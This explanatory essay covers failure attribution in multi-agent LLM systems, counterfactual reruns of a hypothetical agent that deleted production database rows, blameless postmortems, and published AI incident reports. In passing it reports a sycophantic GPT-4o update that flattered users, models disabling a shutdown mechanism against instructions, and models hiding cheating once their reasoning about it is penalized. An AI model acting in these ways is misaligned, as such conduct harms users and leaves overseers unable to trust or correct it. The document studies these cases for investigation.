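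### Naming the agent and naming the step

Since status codes don't identify these mistakes, someone has to read the content. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that require research. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their 126 logs have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

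For each failure, the task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* such that the run fails as it stands but succeeds once step *t* is corrected.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the logs, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. The definition describes a rerun, but the experts applied it by reading the logs, so each label is an informed judgment about what would have happened.

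The definition also covers only what agents did during the run, so in the database run it excludes the outdated note, which another agent wrote a month earlier. The decisive mistake might be model call 6, if the model should have checked the address in the notes, or model call 31, if it should have asked before deleting. Under the definition, call 6 takes priority because it came first. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for some of this disagreement by scoring a ranked list of steps, including steps that only some people would blame.

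Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Giving it the whole log worked best for naming the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Showing it one step at a time worked best for finding the exact faulty step, but average accuracy was only 14.2%. On the short logs, a random guess finds the step 19% of the time, which is better than GPT-4o did with the whole log. On the longest logs, every method scored close to zero.

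### How far the scores have moved

Newer models are much better at identifying the faulty step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the 126 short logs, showing them each whole log at once. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified the exact step in 45.2% of cases. Repeated runs of the later GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on both types of log, with separate scores for identifying the agent and the step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used all 184 failures to compare plain prompting with a more elaborate method.

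| Study | Model and method | Logs | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | GPT-4o, whole log | Short | 51–54% | 13–14% |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | GPT-4o, whole log | Long | 53–55% | 4–5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.5, whole log | Short | not scored | 45% |
| Zheng, Wu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, plain prompting | Short | 67% | 51% |
| Zheng, Wu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, plain prompting | Long | 82% | 36% |
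| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2, whole log | All | 63% | 18% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | All | 72% | 53% |

On the long logs, Claude Opus 5 names the right agent about four times in five but the right step only about one time in three. Naming the agent is easier because Magentic-One has only five agents but often takes dozens of steps. The scores Zheng, Wu and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so a single long log would move a score by more than three points. For an agent that works alone, like the database agent, only the step score matters. An investigator should therefore treat a model's answer as a lead, especially since AI analysts also made errors in METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident.

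Part of the remaining difficulty may be in how the model answers rather than in how it reads the log. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small models as they read the short logs. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model's activations contain information that is missing from its answers. They may be right, but the comparison probably overstates the gap because the classifier, unlike the prompted model, was trained on labeled logs from the same dataset.

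In DeFA, a language model first builds a graph of which steps used which earlier results, one of the graphs of possible influence discussed above. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the graph and chooses one as the faulty step. In an example from Deng and colleagues, an agent has to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. Step 12 retrieves a table that correctly lists *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent leaves that film out of the comparison, and step 19 gives the answer as five instead of six. DeFA picks step 16, as the experts did.

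With GLM-5.2, DeFA beats plain prompting by 35 percentage points at finding the exact faulty step. The gain looks smaller if near misses count. DeFA scores 57.1% and plain prompting 46.7% when an answer can be one step away, and 71.7% and 68.5% when it can be up to three steps away. Plain prompting often picks a step right next to the faulty one, and an investigator would read the neighboring steps anyway.

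Planted mistakes are easier to find than natural ones. Deng and colleagues also tested 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer dataset whose creators inserted errors deliberately. Plain prompting of GLM-5.2 found the exact faulty step in 69.7% of these runs, compared with 17.9% on the original dataset. DeFA found it in 80.3% of the Who&When Pro runs. Some of the planted cases have more than one accepted answer, which also raises the scores. Scores on a company's own incidents will probably be lower, because those mistakes occur naturally.

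*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) repeats the Who&When task with complete execution traces, and Zheng, Wu and colleagues report that these traces can also substantially improve accuracy.

### Finding every error in a trace

In Who&When, a model has to identify one mistake per log, but a run can contain many. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 OpenTelemetry traces from agents that searched for information or fixed software. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. A model then had to find the errors, name the span that contained each one and assign it a category such as "tool selection error".

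The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the search tasks and 5.0% on the software tasks when both the category and the span had to be right. For the span alone, it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. The software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process traces of that size. Scores also tended to fall as traces grew longer. These are 2025 models, so newer ones would probably do better, as they have on Who&When.

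Even a model that scored well on TRAIL might not be able to explain an incident. About 42% of the marked errors were formatting mistakes or failures to follow an instruction, and many of these did little harm. In the database run, a model could correctly report ten such errors and miss the outdated address.

### Faults that leave no error

Some failures start in the software around the model. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault, including broken tools, delays, corrupted results and messages to the wrong agent, in five systems of cooperating agents. Each system ran five tasks, once with each fault and once without any, which produced 275 traces. They took the labels from the faults they had planted. An automated check compared each faulty trace with the fault-free run of the same task to confirm that the fault had left the expected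 sign.

They then removed the labels and asked five language models to diagnose the traces. DeepSeek-v4-pro, by far the most capable of the five, named the right fault in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31% of cases, and both the right fault and the right component in 22%. They didn't test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best available model may well score higher.

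The results for individual faults are more informative than the average. When a tool returned an explicit error, DeepSeek-v4-pro had the right fault among its top three answers in 24 of 25 cases. It did so in only 1 of 25 cases when the system let through a request that a guardrail (an automatic check on what an agent may do) should have blocked. This is because the forged approval looks exactly like a real one, so a reader has to work out from the company's policy that the request should have been refused.

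A fault-free trace of the same task helped identify some faults. For Qwen3-14B, it raised the share of cases in which the right fault ranked in the top three by 55 percentage points for oversized outputs and 35 for slow tools, since both stand out beside a normal run. It didn't help with the forged approvals, and it made corrupted tool results slightly harder to identify. The outdated note resembles these difficult cases because it is well-formed text with a plausible address, and nothing in the trace marks it as old.

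### Rerunning the database agent

Reading the trace can make the note a suspect. To test the suspicion, an engineer changes the note and checks whether the agent's behavior changes too:

1. Choose the outcome to count. Here it is a request to delete rows from the production database. The software can end a rerun as soon as the model makes that request, so no rerun deletes anything.
2. Restore the state just before model call 6, the first call with the note in its input. This requires the exact input text, the tool definitions, the model version and settings, and copies of the files and databases as they were at that moment.
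3. Prepare two versions that differ in one thing. One has the original note, and the other has the same note with the right address.
4. Run each version many times.
5. Compare how often the outcome occurs.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Version of the note | Reruns | Deletion requested |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated address | 20 | 14 |
| Correct address | 20 | 1 |

If the address made no difference, the 15 deletions would split this unevenly by chance only about once in 25,000 tries. With five reruns of each version, a result of 3 against 1 would be almost no evidence that the address matters, because a gap at least that large occurs by chance about half the time.

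The counts also help show what caused the original deletion. Suppose the true deletion rates are 70% with the outdated address and 5% with the correct one. Out of 100 runs with the outdated address, 70 would end in a deletion, and at most 5 of those would also have done so with the correct address. At least 65 of the 70 deletions, or 93%, would therefore not have happened with the correct address. With only 20 reruns for each address, the true rates are uncertain (the first could plausibly be from 46% to 88%), but the note very likely caused the original deletion.

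More versions can test the other explanations. If the model chose the production database because an earlier tool result listed it first, changing the order of that list should reduce the deletions. Another version could change an unrelated line of the notes to check whether any edit at all changes the model's behavior.

The point from which the engineer restarts the run also matters. Suppose the model copied the wrong address from the note into a plan at call 6. An engineer who corrects only the note and restarts at call 31 might still get a deletion every time, because the plan still contains the wrong address, and might wrongly conclude that the note wasn't a cause. That rerun tests only the note's direct effect from call 31 onward. Restarting at call 6 also includes its indirect effects through the plan.

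Restarting at call 31, however, uses far fewer tokens. With the input sizes assumed earlier, calls 6 to 31 take in about 1.04 million tokens per rerun, or roughly 42 million for all 40. Restarting at call 31 needs one model call per rerun and 2.6 million tokens in total. It makes sense to begin there, with the address corrected in both the note and the plan, and to do the longer reruns if the result is worth following up.

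### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose an engineer corrects the note, reruns the agent once and gets no deletion. This doesn't prove that the outdated note caused the deletion, because 6 of the 20 reruns with that note also ended without one. Even if the note were irrelevant, a single rerun would have a 30% chance of appearing to confirm the engineer's suspicion.

Small differences add up over a long run. If the model has a 98% chance of repeating each choice, the chance that it repeats 30 choices in a row is

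0.98^30 ≈ 0.55.

Nearly half of the reruns would therefore depart from the original somewhere, even with nothing changed. A departure sometimes changes the result, though often it doesn't. In *Claw-Eval*, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted a group of general tasks three times each. It succeeded at least once on 91.3% of the tasks and all three times on 75.2%, so it had both successes and failures on about one task in six.

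Huo and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a defect, a random choice by the model or a condition in its environment. They recommend controlling or replaying the random parts of a run, or at least logging them.

### What changes between runs

One source of variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token.

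Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same output, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues reran their diagnosis at temperature zero with DeepSeek-v4-pro, using its provider's service, and 48% of its top answers changed. Its overall accuracy moved by less than a point, so the average was far more dependable than any single diagnosis. Results from the models they ran on their own machines were fully reproducible.

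They don't explain the difference, but shared hardware is a likely reason. A provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the last digit. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

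The original model may also be unavailable, because providers retire old versions. If a newer model never orders the deletion with either version of the note, that is reassuring about the newer model but is little evidence of what caused the incident. A company that runs a model with downloadable weights can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

The outside world also changes. By the time of the investigation, the deleted rows are no longer in the production database, and the notes and websites the agent read may have changed. Even the date can matter if the agent must decide which rows are old. Running the original and changed versions during the same period, in random order, at least exposes both to the same conditions.

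### Recorded results and live tools

An engineer can keep the agent's environment the same in a rerun by replaying recorded tool results. When the model requests a file it also requested in the original run, the software returns the recorded text without opening the file. This is safe and uses few resources, and it works even if the file no longer exists. Replaying requires complete recorded content, including the results of failed calls.

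If the model makes a new request during replay, such as querying a table it never queried in the original run, there is no recorded result to return. Stopping all such reruns would bias the comparison, because the correct address is supposed to lead the agent to different actions. A language model could invent a plausible result, but the outcome of the rerun would then depend partly on what it invented.

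Live tools can answer any request, but they can also do damage. For the database agent, the engineer would need copies of both databases, restored from backups, on a network from which the agent cannot reach the originals. Other services, such as a payment company or another firm's agent, are harder to copy. It is often practical to use recorded results for outside services and live copies of the company's own systems. The engineer should report how many reruns in each group ended because a recorded result was missing.

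### Methods that intervene in a run

Several published methods automate parts of this test. The llmmas-otel tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can shorten or drop a message, or replace a tool's result with a malformed one, and it records the change on the affected span. An engineer can then compare normal and altered runs step by step. The published version adds faults to a working system, but an investigator usually needs to remove a suspected fault from a failed run.

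AgenTracer (2026) uses reruns to train a model that locates mistakes. It replays runs with a step changed and also plants errors in selected steps, so that the faulty step is known in advance. This labels the mistakes without the hours of reading that Who&When needed. Zhao and colleagues put the AgenTracer dataset at more than 2,000 pairs. DoVer (2026) is closer to an investigation because it starts with hypotheses about why a run failed and tests them by intervening.

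FAMAS (2026) is useful when investigators don't yet suspect a particular step. According to Deng and colleagues, it runs the same task repeatedly and uses the variation between runs to estimate how suspicious each action is. Investigators could compare the 20 reruns with the outdated note in the same way. If the model copied the address into its plan in all 14 reruns that ended in a deletion and in none of the other 6, the plan would be the next thing to test.

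DeFA asks a language model to judge whether a correction would have made the run succeed, instead of rerunning the agent to find out. Deng and colleagues tested its diagnoses indirectly, by feeding them into a system that writes advice for an agent's later tasks. The agent's accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same system ran without the diagnoses. That is good evidence that the diagnoses are useful, but general advice can help even when the diagnosis behind it picks the wrong step.

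Investigators can also identify the wrong step from an actual rerun if the change does too much. Adding the sentence "never touch the production database" at almost any point before model call 31 would probably prevent the deletion, but that wouldn't mean every earlier step caused it. The change should correct only the suspected cause, which is why the test above replaces one address and leaves the rest of the note unchanged.

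## Running a blameless postmortem on a language-model service

Reruns of the database agent could show that the outdated note caused the deletion, but not why nobody corrected the note when the address changed, or why an agent cleaning up a test database had permission to delete rows from the production one. The people who made those decisions know the most about them, and a blameless postmortem is largely a way to get those people to talk honestly about what happened.

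### Etsy and the second story

John Allspaw described the blameless postmortem in May 2012 on the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace, and appears to have coined the term. He reposted the essay on his own blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. It draws on accident research, especially Sidney Dekker's. Dekker uses "Bad Apple Theory" for the traditional view that a company gets rid of mistakes by getting rid of the people who make them. Etsy aimed instead for what Dekker calls a just culture, which tries to balance safety and accountability by investigating the situation a person was in when they made a mistake.

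Allspaw also borrows the distinction between "first stories" and "second stories" from the book *Behind Human Error*. In a first story, human error caused the failure, and the remedy is to tell people to be more careful. A second story treats the error as an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organization, and explains why the action made sense to the person at the time. For the database run, the first story might be that an engineer forgot to update the setup notes. The second might be that the checklist for moving a database didn't mention the notes and nobody had told the engineer that agents read them, problems that a reprimand wouldn't fix.

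### Why fear of punishment spoils the evidence

Allspaw wants the engineers involved to describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they assumed, and how they understood events as they happened. Logs and traces can show the actions and many of the effects, but they rarely contain expectations or assumptions. If the engineers keep quiet about those, investigators may never learn them.

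Allspaw describes a cycle in which a company punishes an engineer for an incident, other engineers stop sharing details to protect themselves, and managers learn less about how people really do the work. Hidden weaknesses then remain until they cause another incident, and the cycle repeats.

Allspaw gives no measurements to support this argument about incentives, but some examples are encouraging. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes staff who volunteered accounts of their errors so that colleagues could avoid them. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's first book on site reliability engineering, describes a company-wide meeting in 2014 at which an engineer explained how a new release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer received applause and two small bonuses for undoing the change quickly. The chapter also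 credits postmortems with reducing outages at Google, but offers no comparison with teams that didn't write them. The evidence that people speak more freely when it is safe is therefore stronger than the evidence that outages then become rarer.

### How Google writes a postmortem

Google advises teams to decide in advance which incidents require a postmortem. Google lists these common triggers:

- An outage or degradation that users can see, beyond a set threshold
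- Any loss of data
- Intervention by the engineer on call, such as undoing a release
- A resolution time above a set threshold
- A monitoring failure, which usually means that a person discovered the problem

Anyone with a stake in an incident can also request a postmortem. The writers have to assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had.

A later Google workbook also has a chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, which works through a real incident. Google keeps some of its servers in other companies' buildings, and automated software erases the disks when it retires a rack. The software first lists the active machines in the rack. It then gives the erasing program a list of all machines of this type worldwide, with the rack's list as a filter. In the incident, the erasure succeeded but a later step failed, so engineers reran the whole job.

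| | Active machines in the rack | What the program did with the list | Disks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | All of them | Erased only the listed machines | One rack |
| Second run | None, since their disks were already blank | Treated an empty list as no filter | Every machine of this type worldwide |

The erasure took minutes, and reinstalling the machines took two days. Google's main datacenters handled the traffic in the meantime, so service was slightly slower and few users noticed.

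The workbook compares a deliberately bad postmortem of this incident with the one Google's engineers actually wrote:

| Part | Bad version | Actual version |
|---|---|---|
| Background and glossary | Blank | Explains the key terms |
| Impact | Gives only the duration | Adds traffic levels and other measurements, with links to the data |
| Root causes and trigger | Holds one engineer responsible | Describes the gaps in the system's design |
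| Action items | Vague, mostly without owners, and all at the same priority | Each has an owner, a priority and a tracking number |
| Publication | After four months, to the team only | In less than a week |

The bad version of the postmortem includes an action item to make people less error-prone. Google considers changing automated systems more reliable than changing human behavior. A good action item also has a checkable end state, such as an alert that goes off when more than a certain share of machines goes out of service.

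Senior engineers review the draft to check whether the team saved the important data, assessed the full impact, looked deeply enough for causes and prioritized the fixes appropriately. The team then shares the postmortem as widely as is useful, without any information that could identify a user. Google stores thousands of postmortems, going back to 2009, in a searchable database, and files each action item in the same system as its software bugs so that managers can see which are still open. The workbook warns that if a company rewards people for writing postmortems but not for finishing the fixes, unfinished fixes will accumulate.

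Three years after the disk erasure, a similar incident took some of these machines out of service. According to Google, the fixes from the original postmortem made the second incident far smaller and slower to spread. This is a single case, but it is more persuasive than the general claim about outages because the same weakness was tested twice.

### Accountability and disguised blame

Some engineers think blameless postmortems have gone too far. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* is subtitled "Fault isn't a four letter word". The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* describes managers who see an employee cause an incident and face no repercussions, and who conclude that nobody is accountable.

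Allspaw replies that engineers are still accountable, but for explaining the failure and helping to prevent the next one, which Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls "forward-looking accountability". This works well for an honest mistake but less well when the same person keeps causing incidents or ignores several warnings. The Friday Deploy says repeated mistakes by one person probably point to a problem with that person, whereas the same mistake by many people points to a problem with the system. Even ignored warnings can have an innocent explanation, for instance if every example in the documentation includes the option that turns them off.

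A manager can deal with someone's poor performance outside the postmortem. But if the manager uses what the person admitted in the postmortem, colleagues will notice and be more careful about what they admit next time. A company that wants both discipline and candor therefore has to keep the two processes separate, and its staff have to believe they are separate.

Blame can also take politer forms. A team may write "human error" as the root cause and promise to take more care, or refuse to discuss what a colleague did because the meeting is supposed to be blameless. Either way, the investigation ends before anyone has explained the mistake. Google gives the example of an engineer who accuses a manager by asking, "why aren't you making sure that everyone finishes the training?" Google suggests asking instead whether people should complete the training before they go on call, and whether the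 company relies too much on training.

### The trouble with a single root cause

*The Blameless Postmortem*, from PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, attributes failures in complex systems to several interacting conditions. In the disk erasure, the software mishandled empty lists, a failure led engineers to repeat the job, and no strict limit controlled how fast the software could erase machines. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the outage would have been much smaller or would not have happened. Calling one of them "the" root cause is mostly a decision about what to fix. Google's chapters allow for several root causes, but a template with a box for them still encourages people to stop investigating once they have filled it in.

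Google's reliability engineers have since taken up the methods of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. Their website lists material on one of these methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, alongside the rewritten second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*, edited by Beyer, Jones and colleagues. Leveson's methods are based on her System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. An accident happens when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a controller has wrong or missing information, and it can happen without any part breaking. System-Theoretic Process Analysis looks for such situations in advance, while Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) works backward from an accident.

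An analyst using CAST on the disk erasure would draw the chain of control from the engineers to the automation, the erasing program and the machines. At each level, the analyst would ask what information was available and why the action seemed safe. The automation requested the rack's active machines and correctly received an empty list. It passed that list to the erasing program, which handled empty lists differently from how the automation's programmers expected. The analyst would then move up the chain and ask why there was no stricter limit, and whether anything showed the engineers how many machines the second run would erase.

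This makes it harder to stop at the nearest mistake. It also takes longer. The analysis could continue to budgets and company strategy, so investigators still have to decide where to end it.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic used the postmortem format in September 2025, after weeks of complaints that its Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces them to three faults that overlapped:

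| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4, with the rollout finished by September 18 |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| The most likely token sometimes disappeared | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

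The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. At first, these servers received about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Later messages in the same conversation usually went there too, so some users had a long series of poor answers while others had none.

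The wrong characters came from a configuration mistake on servers that use Google's TPU chips. Some users who asked questions in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others found syntax errors in their code.

The disappearing token was the hardest of the three bugs to diagnose. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Before it picks each token at random, the software discards the unlikely candidates. On the TPU servers, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could give different answers for which token was most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but the workaround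 had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic writes that its evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A simple calculation shows how hard a rare fault is to detect from an average score. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of an evaluation's questions right but only 30% when the request goes to the wrong server. If *m* is the share of requests that go there, the average score is

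0.80 × (1 − *m*) + 0.30 × *m*.

| Share sent to the wrong server | Average score | Questions needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | — |
| 0.8% | 79.6% | about 80,000 |
| 16% | 72% | about 230 |

The last column shows how many questions an evaluation would need for the drop to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. An evaluation of ordinary size therefore had little chance of finding the fault during most of August. Even at the peak, it could have found the fault only if its requests passed through the same routing software as users' requests.

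The three faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, because Anthropic had no clear way to match user reports with recent system changes.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve its users, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. By the workbook's standards, the character test is a better action item than "more sensitive" evaluations because it is easier to check that it exists and works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent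 lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and thought Anthropic was relying more heavily on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the disappearing token, which was a calculation error, but testing the sampling code would not have helped with the misdirected requests.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night its engineers changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

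OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training uses to make some responses more likely than others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes.

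Before release, OpenAI evaluated the update on prepared questions and tried it with a small number of users. Both gave good results. But none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, so adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped. In the user trial, OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences and usage. Training had used similar ratings as a reward, so good ratings in the trial were weak evidence that the model was better for people.

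Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and now calls that the wrong decision. Its account also explains that the decision seemed reasonable at the time because the numbers were favorable and only a few testers had vague doubts. This explanation makes the account a second story in Allspaw's sense. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compares the account to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was a fault in an AI's personality.

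OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future releases over behavior problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a number. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and fuller release notes. The commitment about testers' impressions matters most because it addresses the release decision itself, but outsiders cannot easily verify it because a blocked release may never become public.

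### Claude Code in 2026

On April 23, 2026, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its coding agent. It again attributes weeks of confusing complaints to three overlapping changes, but these were in the software around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long delays had made the program look frozen. It reversed the decision on April 7 after users said they preferred better answers. On April 16, after weeks of testing had shown no harm, it added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the length instruction on April 20. Removing a line to measure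 its effect is the same kind of test as correcting one address in the database agent's notes and running the agent again.

The remaining change, on March 26, was meant to save computation when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to remove the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less of the text that explained its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool calls. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

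An ordinary trace would have helped little, because each model call could succeed even with part of its input missing. A list of the messages in each call's input should have exposed the problem, since the older reasoning would have disappeared from the list turn after turn.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of the program, to evaluate on each model every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. It also ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. LeadDev quotes an observer who called the postmortem constructive but noted that it appeared about seven weeks after the first of the changes it described.

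### What language models required beyond the old template

Much of Google's procedure worked unchanged. All three accounts have a dated timeline, treat several causes separately and end with planned fixes, and none blames a named employee. The usual emergency remedy, undoing a recent change before understanding it, also worked. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4 even though it couldn't reproduce the disappearing-token fault there. The public versions don't give each fix an owner, a priority and a deadline, so readers can't track the fixes as Google's managers can.

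Google's postmortem triggers are harder to apply to a language-model service. A team can set a threshold for errors or delays because every server records them, but a threshold for worse answers requires a measure of quality. Evaluations provide one, but they have to run after release as well as before, because a routing change can make answers worse even if the model hasn't changed. Evaluations also cover only the qualities someone thought to measure.

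User reports can fill part of that gap. In all three incidents, users noticed problems that the company's tests had missed. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), includes thanks to users whose detailed reports helped the company isolate the 2025 faults. In 2026 Anthropic gives users even more credit, especially those who posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Such a report is much more useful than a rating because it includes what the user asked and what went wrong. OpenAI's experience also suggests that ratings are risky as a reward in training. The volume of reports makes real faults hard to spot. Some users are always unhappy, and in August 2025 the early complaints looked like normal variation. Automatically matching complaints with the dates of recent changes would at least have made the jump on August 29 easier to explain.

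Google could easily keep users' identities out of its postmortems because a list of servers and times was usually enough to explain an outage. But someone investigating a language model's bad answers needs to read some of them. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, and Anthropic writes that this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. The company decided to keep the restrictions and build better tools for examining the conversations that users submit. The restrictions protect users who never agreed to have an engineer read their messages, but they also mean faults that nobody reports will take longer to find.

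In all of these incidents, people made the harmful changes and could explain what they had expected to happen. It is less obvious how to write a blameless account when an agent took the harmful action, as in the incident that OpenAI's August 2026 report covers.

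## Explaining why an agent acted as it did

A blameless postmortem of the database deletion could treat the engineers as usual, assuming that they meant well and asking what they knew. But the agent requested the deletion, and investigators can't simply assume that an agent meant well or rely on its answers.

### What is left of the blameless rule

Google gives a practical reason for not blaming individuals: "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes". This reason doesn't apply to an AI agent, because the developer can retrain its model and the company that runs it can change its instructions, tools or model. The agent is part of the system that needs fixing, so a postmortem can state plainly that it did something wrong.

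An agent has no job to lose, so nobody has to promise it safety to get an honest answer. But punishment can still make the evidence less reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalizing models during training for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide the behavior. If a developer responds to an incident by training a model not to write incriminating reasoning, the model may therefore keep cheating without revealing it.

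The assumption of good intentions is the hardest part of a blameless postmortem to apply to AI agents. It is a sensible default for employees, but an investigation of an agent has to establish whether its intentions were good. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action a mistake if the AI system didn't realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway. The two need different fixes. A filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them would probably stop a confused agent, but an agent deliberately evading its instructions might look for a way around the filter.

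Alarming behavior often has an innocent explanation, and the same essay lists ten examples. In one, models working on math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Although this looked like self-preservation, it stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. An investigator should therefore assume neither good nor bad motives.

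The blameless rule still applies in full to the people who wrote the note, granted the permission and chose the model.

### Three separate questions

"Why did the agent delete the rows?" combines three questions that need different evidence:

| Question | Possible answer for the database run | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What information and tools did the agent have? | A note with an outdated address, and a tool that could delete rows | Inputs of the model calls, tool definitions |
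| What in its training or set-up made the action likely? | Training that rewarded finishing a task more than stopping to ask | Reruns, standing instructions, the developer's training records |
| Which human decisions let the action do harm? | One account for both databases, and no approval step for deletions | Permission records, interviews |

Ezell and colleagues divide causes in a similar way. System factors are the features of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors belong to the particular use, and include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. The third group, cognitive errors, describes how the agent's handling of the task broke down, without assuming that it thinks like a person. For the database run, the four kinds of cognitive error would give four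 explanations of the same deletion:

- Observation: the agent overlooked a line in a tool result that identified the database as production.
- Understanding: it took the line into account but misread what it meant for the task.
- Decision-making: it noted the conflict with the setup notes and deleted the rows without asking.
- Action execution: it chose the right database but wrote a command that ran on the wrong one.

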